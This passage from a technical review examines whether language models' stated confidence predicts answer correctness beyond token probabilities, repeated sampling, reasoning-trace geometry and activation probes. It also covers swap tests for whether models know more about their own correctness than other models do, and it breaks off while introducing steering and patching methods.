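The self-report's incremental value is how much it improves prediction when added to the other signals. To measure it, a researcher trains one predictor on the other signals and a second on the same signals plus the self-report, then compares their AUROCs on new questions. The questions must be new because an extra input, even random noise, nearly always improves the fit to the training questions.

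A report can predict correctness well and still have no incremental value. In this invented example, a researcher asks a model 200 questions several times each and records whether the repeated answers agree and whether the model reports being sure:

| Repeated answers | Report | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Sure | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Agree | Unsure | 8 | 2 | 80% |
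| Disagree | Sure | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Disagree | Unsure | 27 | 63 | 30% |

Used alone, the self-report predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. The model is right 75% of the time when it says it is sure and 35% when it says it isn't. But once the researcher knows whether the answers agree, the report makes no difference to the chance that the model is right. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.75 with or without the report.

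A self-report that predicts correctness poorly on its own can also add a lot when combined with other signals. Suppose the model says it is unsure about only ten answers, all of them wrong, and gives the same ten answers when asked again. The self-report misses the other 80 errors, so its AUROC is only 0.56. Adding it to agreement between repeated answers raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82, because it flags errors that the model repeats.

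Many studies use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the extra signal improves the predictor's fit by more than chance would. An improvement can be statistically significant but still small. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence derived from a model's answer probabilities improved predictions on 63,500 visual judgements, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ and an increase in AUROC from 0.952 to 0.970.

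Pooling several models can also make the self-report look more informative than it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one unusual task and found that stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A predictor trained on all six could use stated confidence to identify the more accurate models without learning to tell any model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

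### Three signals from reasoning text

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of incremental value in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B reason about questions from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MedQA (medical licensing questions) without seeing the multiple-choice options, then compared three signals.

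The first, coverage, is whether the right answer is among the candidates. A second model proposes several lists of possible answers, and a third, GPT-5-mini, counts how many lists contain the right one.

The second, geometry, measures how the reasoning text converges on an answer. The researchers cut each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and use an embedding model to turn each window, and each candidate answer, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure the distance D between the second-to-last window and each candidate. (They avoid the last window because it often just restates the model's answer.) When the candidates are the benchmark's own options, the probability of candidate j is

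P(j) = exp(βDⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βDₖ)

where β is a negative number fitted to questions with known answers. Gemini's β on MedQA was about −25. With that value, four options at distances of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40 would give the closest one a probability of about 60%.

For stated confidence, the researchers show the model its own trace and ask for a number from 0 to 100.

Combining three benchmarks, three reasoning models and two proposing models gives 18 settings, each with about 200 questions. In likelihood-ratio tests, coverage added information beyond the other two signals in all 18 settings, geometry did so in 16, and stated confidence in 6. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one positive result in 18 tests, so stated confidence probably adds something in a few settings.

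The AUROCs on held-out questions are less encouraging. Adding stated confidence to coverage and geometry raised AUROC in eight settings, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three. The median AUROC was 0.80 without stated confidence and 0.78 with it. AUROC can fall because a predictor trained on so few questions may learn chance patterns in the extra inputs.

Coverage has an unfair advantage in this comparison, though, because GPT-5-mini needs the correct answer to calculate it, and someone using a model on a new question doesn't have that answer. A fairer comparison leaves coverage out and adds stated confidence to geometry alone. This changes AUROC by an average of +0.05 for Claude, +0.01 for Gemini and −0.01 for Llama. The largest gain is for Claude on MedQA, from 0.62 to 0.77.

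Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also report the gain over geometry when the candidates are the benchmark's own options:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence alone | Gain over geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 80.5% | 0.751 | 0.002 |
| MedQA, Claude | 74.4% | 0.787 | 0.017 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 65.3% | 0.628 | 0.055 |
| GPQA, Claude | 50.8% | 0.580 | 0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 80.0% | 0.633 | 0.016 |
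| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 72.5% | 0.738 | 0.112 |

Gemini's stated confidence on MedQA predicted correctness well by itself but added almost nothing, like the report in the invented table. Claude's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro had a slightly lower AUROC but added 0.112. This may be partly because geometry left more room for improvement there. In separate tests, geometry reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini on MedQA but only 0.62 to 0.64 for Claude on MMLU-Pro.

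The researchers suggest that stated confidence adds most when the model is competent and gives similar numbers each time it is asked. Gemini on MMLU-Pro doesn't fit this explanation. It was more accurate than Claude and gave steadier numbers, but its stated confidence added only 0.016. With only six settings, it is hard to predict where asking will help.

Stated confidence may have an advantage on mistakes that the model makes consistently. When no trace reached the correct answer, the traces often agreed on the same wrong one. The AUROC for distinguishing these errors from correct answers was 0.48 to 0.61 for the share of traces that agreed and 0.60 to 0.77 for stated confidence. Agreement also tended to be higher on these errors than on errors where at least one trace reached the correct answer. Stated confidence mostly did not show this pattern, though it was close to chance at separating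 the two kinds of error.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

In models that answer without long reasoning, stated confidence seems to add very little to what token probability already indicates about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four such models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Of what the two measures together explained about correctness, 42% to 87% could be explained only by token probability, and a median of 2% only by stated confidence.

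Kumaran also removed from stated confidence whatever token probability could predict, and vice versa. The remaining part of stated confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49, while the remaining part of token probability had a median of 0.69.

For reasoning models, however, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven settings. A reasoning model may have chosen its answer long before it writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter can be high even if the trace expressed a lot of doubt.

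Token probabilities can also provide much of the information in repeated answers. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) scores a short factual answer using only the 100 most likely tokens at the position of its first meaningful token. The score is 1 − H / log 100, where H is the entropy of their probabilities, so it is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two trivia datasets, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning between repeated answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. Adding agreement to the first-token score raised AUROC by only 0.021. The paper didn't test what stated confidence would add.

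Results are more mixed when the other signal is agreement between sampled answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining agreement with stated confidence gave large gains with only two samples, and helped more than taking further samples for either signal alone. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so some of the gain may come from stated confidence having a finer scale, which breaks ties between answers with the same agreement score.

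Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that combining stated confidence with agreement between answers brought no reliable benefit over stated confidence alone, contrary to what most of these studies would suggest. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, while agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are very uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors. In six of those 17 errors, all three further answers supported the wrong answer.

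### Following uncertainty through a trace

A single probability at the end of a trace leaves out how the model got there, so *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) measures uncertainty at every token. One measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Another is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5. The third estimates how well the training data supports that token, using gradients, which show how much a small change to the network would alter p. At each point in the trace, the paper also applies the same three measures to the model's eventual answer.

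This produces six curves per trace. Five numbers summarize each curve: its average level in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier then uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is correct.

On grade-school mathematics, it reached AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Incorrect traces generally had higher uncertainty, and it fell less as the trace went on. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, its AUROC ranged from 0.799 for Llama 3.1 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5, the model with the best score on mathematics.

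Using only the first 300 tokens, the method reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on mathematics. Many solutions to grade-school problems aren't much longer than that, so 300 tokens may not be as early as it sounds. Grünefeld and colleagues didn't compare their method with stated confidence or test whether combining the two would do better.

Probes can also predict correctness while a model is still reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a new attempt, and had another model grade the answer each attempt reached. They then trained a probe on the reasoning model's activations at the end of each attempt. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on competition mathematics. ECE was usually 0.10 or less.

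The probes worked less well on problems unlike those they were trained on. A probe trained on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had an AUROC of 0.84 on similar problems but 0.63 on logic questions. Probes trained on other datasets were also badly calibrated on competition problems, with ECEs of 0.25 to 0.31.

Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop the model once an answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. So without the probe, the model kept reasoning after its activations indicated that the answer was right.

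A probe trained to predict correctness may rely on anything that predicts it, including how hard the question is. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tracked more specific concepts. They generated pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, then took the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets. This difference is a direction in the model's activations that they can measure in any text.

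They tracked these features through Qwen3-8B's reasoning on science and mathematics questions. Correct and incorrect traces began with similar levels of uncertainty. Correct traces shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while incorrect ones continued to show uncertainty. Incorrect traces also scored higher on a feature for honestly admitting ignorance.

These are differences between averages, and the study reports no AUROC for predicting correctness. Question difficulty could explain the differences, as with doubts written in a trace.

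### Small models and their unreliable numbers

Small models' stated confidence can be much worse calibrated than their token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. Stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability for every model, by 0.286 to 0.582. Mistral-7B had the largest gap (0.707 versus 0.125). On four easier benchmarks, the differences were smaller, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower ECE.

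The audit measures calibration, so it can't show whether stated confidence would improve a predictor of correctness that already uses token probability. Adjusting the stated values using graded answers can fix poor calibration, but it can't replace missing values. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of responses on three of the five benchmarks.

If the information exists elsewhere in the model, training might bring it into the self-report. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the AUROC on the same 1,000 trivia questions was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of the first token, and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes at various points in the network.

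Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The first version of this training, which was preregistered, used only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. AUROC fell to 0.509.

A second version, designed after this failure, used all 2,000 questions and reached 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence values in random order got 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%. The change in answers may have made errors easier to predict.

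The study calls its training target self-consistency, but the target is based on how many answers are correct, not how many match. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but have a target of 5%. The training therefore used an answer key to teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get right. The trained report did better than first-token entropy but worse than the best probe on the original model. Cacioli didn't test whether combining them would help.

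### Access, cost and when only a self-report is available

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost for each answer | Marked answers needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short request | No |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Text | One full answer per sample | No |
| Geometry of the reasoning | Full reasoning text and candidate answers | Several traces, plus embeddings | Yes |
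| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | No |
| Uncertainty across the trace | Token probabilities, and gradients for the full method | Extra passes through the model | Yes |
| Probe | Activations | Very little after training | Yes |
| Concept features | Activations | Very little after setup | Yes, to predict correctness |

Repeated sampling is often the strongest option for someone who can see only a model's text, but it is expensive. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between samples separated more reliable from less reliable answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, at roughly ten times the cost. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues put the cost of their three signals together at about 2.3 cents per question, against 4.7 cents for comparing ten samples. That saving isn't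 available in ordinary use, because their system includes coverage, which can't be computed without the correct answer.

The developers of many deployed models don't release token probabilities, but anyone who can send a question again can compare the answers. Kumaran calls stated confidence the only measure available for these models, which is true only when someone has a single finished response and can't run the model again, or when another run would cost too much.

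AI agents often can't be run several times on the same task, because repeating an action such as sending a payment could do harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that judging whether two actions mean the same thing is harder than judging whether two written answers do, while an agent can attach a confidence to each action with little extra computation. Even this signal may be missing when the task is hard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave a readable confidence on only three of 50 competition mathematics problems.

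## Does a model know more about its own correctness than another model does?

In most tests, a second model predicts a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does. The main exception is small and occurs on factual questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On these questions, a model's activations contain some information about its own success that the other model's activations lack. Models' stated confidence shows little sign of this information.

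### The swap test

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. A person knows whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but other people have to look for signs.

The swap test looks for the same asymmetry in language models. Models A and B each predict which of A's answers and which of B's answers are correct. If A predicts its own successes better than B does, that alone proves little, because A may be the better judge of anyone's answers. What matters is whether each model does relatively better on its own:

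self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

Here "A on B" is the AUROC of A's predictions about B's answers. If A's AUROC is 0.05 higher than B's on both models' answers, the two differences are +0.05 and −0.05, so the self-advantage is zero. It is also zero if the only difference is that A's answers are easier for both models to predict.

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. They trained copies of both models on each model's past answers, marked right or wrong. Each copy then predicted, from the question alone, whether the model that had given those answers would answer correctly.

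In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with stronger models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 graded answers and tested it on about 3,500 more. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROCs and the self-advantage calculated from them.

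| Models A and B | Predictor sees | A on A | B on A | B on B | A on B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' two models | Question | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.005 |
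| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.014 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Llama3-70B predicted its own success or failure from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would work equally well. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence that both predictors learned something, and about the same amount, about which questions Llama would miss.

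When the predictor sees only the question, the self-advantage is positive in all four rows but never exceeds 0.013. Differences of about that size can arise by chance, since two of the rows come from separate runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, and its AUROC was 0.730 in one and 0.719 in the other. These results fit either a very small self-advantage or none.

When the predictor also sees the answer, the self-advantage turns negative. Qwen2.5-72B then predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A model may also be worse at catching its own errors because it still holds the false beliefs that caused them. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it, while a model with different false beliefs can catch the mistake. Showing the predictor the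 answer therefore mainly tests whether it knows the right one.

Training could also have erased whatever self-knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues ran a test without any training, in which each of five models predicted the correctness of all five models' answers. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model in the group.

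### A predictor that learns from many models

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, a predictor of its correctness can also learn from other models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for the probability Llama gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, which wasn't one of the eight: the trained predictor scored 0.877 and the same kind of self-report scored 0.861.

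A trained predictor should beat an untrained self-report, so a fairer comparison is with a model trained on its own graded answers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.835 when trained to predict only its own correctness, and 0.867 on the same task when trained on graded answers from eight models. The second version had eight times as many answers to learn from, which may explain part of its lead, but seven eighths of them came from other models and still improved its predictions.

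The combined predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, another model whose record it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. A version that was given only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that answered had an AUROC of 0.852, which fell only slightly, to 0.847, without the name.

These results are a good reason to use an outside predictor to find errors. They don't rule out privileged access, though, because a model could have a small private signal that is less useful than a large set of graded answers.

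### Questions on which models disagree

Most questions can't show whether a model has private knowledge of its own correctness, because models tend to get the same ones right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose a probe could perfectly predict from Llama's activations whether Llama would answer a factual question correctly. Its predictions would also be right for Qwen about 80% of the time, without any information specific to Qwen.

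Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before the model answered. For each model, they compared a probe trained on its own activations with the best probe trained on another model's activations. On the full test sets, the model's own probe was not reliably better. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, which suggests that its advantage came from general ability.

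The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other answered incorrectly. They kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, because retraining on this subset would have invalidated the test. Qwen is right in this subset exactly when Llama is wrong, so a probe retrained on Llama's activations could learn to detect Llama's own failures and reverse the prediction. It would then appear to detect Qwen's correctness directly.

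The next table shows the lead of a model's own probe over the best outside probe on these questions, averaged across layers. It includes a later check with the larger Qwen-3-32B. Asterisks mark statistically significant leads.

| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
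| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

When only the three smaller models were compared, the lead on factual questions was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Adding the larger model as a possible outside source reduced that number to seven.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. In AUROC, the leads are only 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models, and the published percentages imply that these models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Removing the questions on which models agree takes away most of the help that probes get from shared difficulty and leaves them very little to predict correctness from.

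Keeping the original probes also has a drawback. On the full set, a probe on Llama's activations can partly rely on signs that Llama will succeed, because Qwen usually succeeds too. On the disagreement questions, Qwen fails when Llama succeeds, so relying on those signs can push the outside probe below chance. A gap between the probes is still evidence that activations contain model-specific information, since the misleading signs are specific to Llama. But some of the gap may come from the outside probe getting worse rather than from extra information in Qwen's own activations.

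In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had two models, A and B, predict their own chances of success on questions that only one of them got right. On the questions only A got right, A's predictions averaged 46% and B's averaged 41%. On the questions only B got right, A's averaged 41% and B's averaged 48%. However, each model had learned from its own record of right and wrong answers, so another model trained on the same record might have predicted as well.

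A self-advantage could also come from similarity between models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on models' judgements about language, an apparent advantage for self-reports came largely from how alike the models were. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so a swap test is more convincing when the two models are closely related. The three smaller models in Ashuach's experiment come from different families.

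### Why facts and mathematics may differ

The private signal on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew stronger in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. Different models remember different facts, so whether one model retrieves a fact is a poor guide to whether another will.

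They conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best outside probe even beat the model's own probe by 0.09 to 0.145 for the three smaller models at their best layers. However, the disagreement sets for this comparison contained only about 140 to 220 questions.

The timing of the measurement could also explain the result. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens but could write up to 2,048 tokens to solve a mathematics problem. A probe at the end of the question can't detect an arithmetic slip that the model makes 500 tokens later. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a model has private information about its mathematics after working through a problem. Zhang and colleagues' probes read activations at the end of each attempt and predicted correctness on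 competition mathematics very well, but the study didn't compare them with probes of another model's activations.

### Twenty models and a shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge in what models state rather than in their activations. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the yes-or-no replies with the results.

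Two models can rate the same questions as hard and still give different replies, because one says "yes" at a lower level of confidence. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that a model has a hidden level of confidence for each question and replies "yes" when that level passes a threshold. They estimated the correlation between these levels for each pair of models, then used factor analysis to find how many separate patterns the correlations contained.

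On SQuAD's general-knowledge questions, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models ranked the questions similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds. The pattern was weaker for law and exam questions. For mathematics and programming, the data didn't fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

A shared sense of difficulty could still be accurate, since models also tend to succeed on the same questions. On SQuAD, the main confidence factor and the main performance factor correlated at 0.59, but much of that came from questions that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong. On questions where the models differed in both confidence and performance, the correlation was 0.23. The same restriction lowered it from 0.38 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.21 to zero on MathBench.

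Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs, testing whether a model that replies yes to a question is more likely to get it right than one that replies no. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if the two are unrelated. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench.

Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. For example, suppose one model refuses every question and always says that it can't answer. Its partner says it can answer 60 questions and gets 50 of them right, and says it can't answer another 40 and gets 10 of them right. The τ for this pair is 0.58, but it measures only how well the partner separates easy questions from hard ones. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the association disappeared on every benchmark except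 MathBench.

Other models' confidence was often a better guide to a model's correctness than its own. Moran and Whiting compared the seven yes-rates from their classifier experiment, each based on one model's repeated replies, with the average of single replies from all the models. The group average predicted the individual model's correctness better in six cases and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model's own yes-rate. An average over many models is less noisy than repeated replies from one, so this comparison doesn't show whether a single other model would predict correctness better than the model itself.

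Uncertainty signals that don't rely on self-report also reflect how hard a problem is for other models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, looked only at mathematics problems that a model had solved. When its answers varied more across rewordings of a problem, more of the other models had failed that problem, with an average correlation of 0.49. The correlation for semantic entropy was 0.44. Even when a model solves a problem, it can be unsure because the problem is hard for models in general.

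### Does solving the problem count as self-knowledge?

The exception on MathBench came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one standard model, whose median τ was 0.129. Neither pairs of two reasoning models nor pairs of two standard models showed a significant association. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it and reported how the attempt had gone.

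Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. They define metacognition as a model assessing its abilities without using them, as when someone may know they can name the capital of Peru before the word "Lima" comes to mind. Yoon and colleagues found that confidence improved as reasoning models wrote more of their traces, and they treat the same behaviour as a real skill in judging confidence.

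A warning that a model gives after a failed attempt helps someone decide whether to rely on it, and people also test their abilities by trying. The attempt is evidence about that particular model. If a model tries a proof and gets stuck, it will probably get stuck again, even if another model would not.

An outsider can often get the same evidence, though, by attempting the problem itself or reading the model's attempt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar issue about models that predict their own behaviour, since a model could succeed by working out the response it would give and then identifying the property it was asked to predict. The paper also discusses a proposal by Song and colleagues to treat privileged access as a model's ability to learn about itself with less computation than an outsider would need. By that standard, solving a problem would count as privileged access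 only if the model learned more about its own success than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

A model doesn't seem to know more about its own correctness than another model does, at least for yes-or-no replies. When two reasoning models differed in confidence, the more confident one was not more likely to succeed, as it should have been if each model's attempt had revealed its own weaknesses. Solving the problem seems to have given reasoning models better information than standard models had, but not information specific to themselves. This behaviour can reasonably be called metacognition, but the evidence doesn't show that models have privileged access to their own correctness.

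### Fame and knowledge

The fame of a question's subject is a shared cue that can raise confidence. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata tested eight model configurations on 200 factual questions, half about subjects with very high Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very low ones. Each model saw a document with a false answer, reasoned about it and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

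Confidence was higher for famous subjects, with a correlation of 0.305 over all the questions. Confidence correlated more strongly with fame than with whether the model knew the fact before seeing the document for GPT-4o (0.31 and 0.21) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.23 and 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two correlations were about equal (0.38 and 0.39).

Among the obscure subjects, confidence did not correlate with page views (−0.005), but it still correlated weakly with whether the model knew the fact (0.134). Jeripity Venkata interprets this as a modest sign of individual self-knowledge, contrary to Moran and Whiting's conclusion. The correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in confidence. It also doesn't come from a swap test, and another model's confidence might have correlated just as well with whether this model knew the fact, because some facts about obscure people are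 easier than others for every model.

Fame is most misleading when a wrong answer is itself well known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped a model's multiple-choice answers by how popular the chosen option was. Average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular.

Activations can be misleading in a similar way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. Because of that association, a model can say he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. The model produces such an error in much the same way as it recalls a fact.

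The researchers divided wrong answers into those that depended heavily on the model's associations with the subject and those that didn't. For Llama-3-8B, detection methods separated correct answers from the less association-dependent errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for the heavily dependent ones. The researchers identified the heavily dependent errors by intervening in the network, so these errors resemble correct recall partly by definition, but other measurements of the activations also showed the resemblance.

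Strong associations accounted for 16% of the model's errors, and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. The private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found probably has the same limit. If it reflects successful retrieval, it can show that a model has nothing to retrieve, but not that the model has retrieved something false.

### What activations contain and what models report

The studies by Xiao and by Ashuach conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model that learns to predict its own correctness can use its own activations, so Xiao's predictors also had access to any information that other models lack. On ordinary question sets, neither study found that a model reliably predicts its own correctness better than another model can. Ashuach and colleagues found such an advantage only after removing the questions on which models agree.

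Agreement between the models can't be hiding a strong signal in Moran and Whiting's result, because their pairwise measure already depends on questions where the models' confidence and performance differ. The main difference between the studies is that Moran and Whiting used the models' own yes-or-no replies, whereas Ashuach and colleagues trained a probe on activations. A model may contain a signal that it doesn't use when it reports its confidence.

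In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy, measured as the probability they assigned to the correct option. After the researchers trained each model together with a probe on its activations, the probe's confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new topics. Because training and the method of reading confidence changed at the same time, the gain doesn't show how much of this information the models had before training.

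On topics unlike the training data, the trained confidence mostly tracked how consistently the model chose one answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was often high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Because consistency is specific to each model, it could give a model an advantage in predicting its own correctness in a swap test. However, an outsider can also measure consistency by asking the model the same question several times.

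Comparing different answers to the same question also removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions when the predictor already accounted for each question's difficulty. They still helped separate correct answers from wrong ones to the same question. This comparison doesn't show whether another model could find the same signal by reading the text.

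The private signal may also be too weak to appear in a yes-or-no reply. Detecting an AUROC lead of 0.015 to 0.034 took a trained probe and thousands of questions, and a model that replies yes to nearly everything would lose most of that lead. None of these studies compared the same models' stated confidence with a probe on questions where the models disagree, and none swapped written doubts between models to see whose doubts best predicted correctness.

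Researchers have made such swaps for predictions of behaviour, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than other models' explanations did, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no advantage to using the same model.

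## Does stated confidence come from an internal state, and does it affect what the model does?

Stated confidence comes at least partly from an internal state that forms around the time a model finishes its answer. The same kind of state also affects whether the model later keeps or withholds the answer. Even so, stated confidence was at best a moderate predictor of correctness in these experiments, and it was almost useless when small models rated each step of their own mathematics.

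A car's fuel gauge works in a similar way. The float in the tank is the internal signal, the needle is the report, and the driver's decision to stop for petrol is the effect. The float can move the needle, and the needle can influence the driver, even if the float sticks near the top and the car keeps running out of petrol. Checking the gauge's accuracy requires measuring the fuel, just as checking a language model's confidence requires comparing it with answers already marked right or wrong.

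### How researchers trace a report to its cause

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about confidence, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

One method is steering. As in Scherbakov and colleagues' study, a difference between average activations, here for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, gives a direction v. Adding this direction to the activations h on a new question gives

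h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If a positive α raises the stated confidence and a negative α lowers it, the direction can influence the report. The experiments below also use several other methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a change in the report suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Scrambles the answer, then restores the original activations at one token | That token holds enough information to bring the confidence back |
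| Ablation | Replaces the activations at one token with an average | The report depends on that token |
| Swapping | Moves activations from one question to another | The activations carry confidence, not only details of the answer |
| Attention blocking | Stops one token from drawing on another | Information normally passes between the two |

Researchers can also edit the written confidence itself and let the model continue. This tests what the report does, not where it comes from.

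### A confidence signal beside the answer

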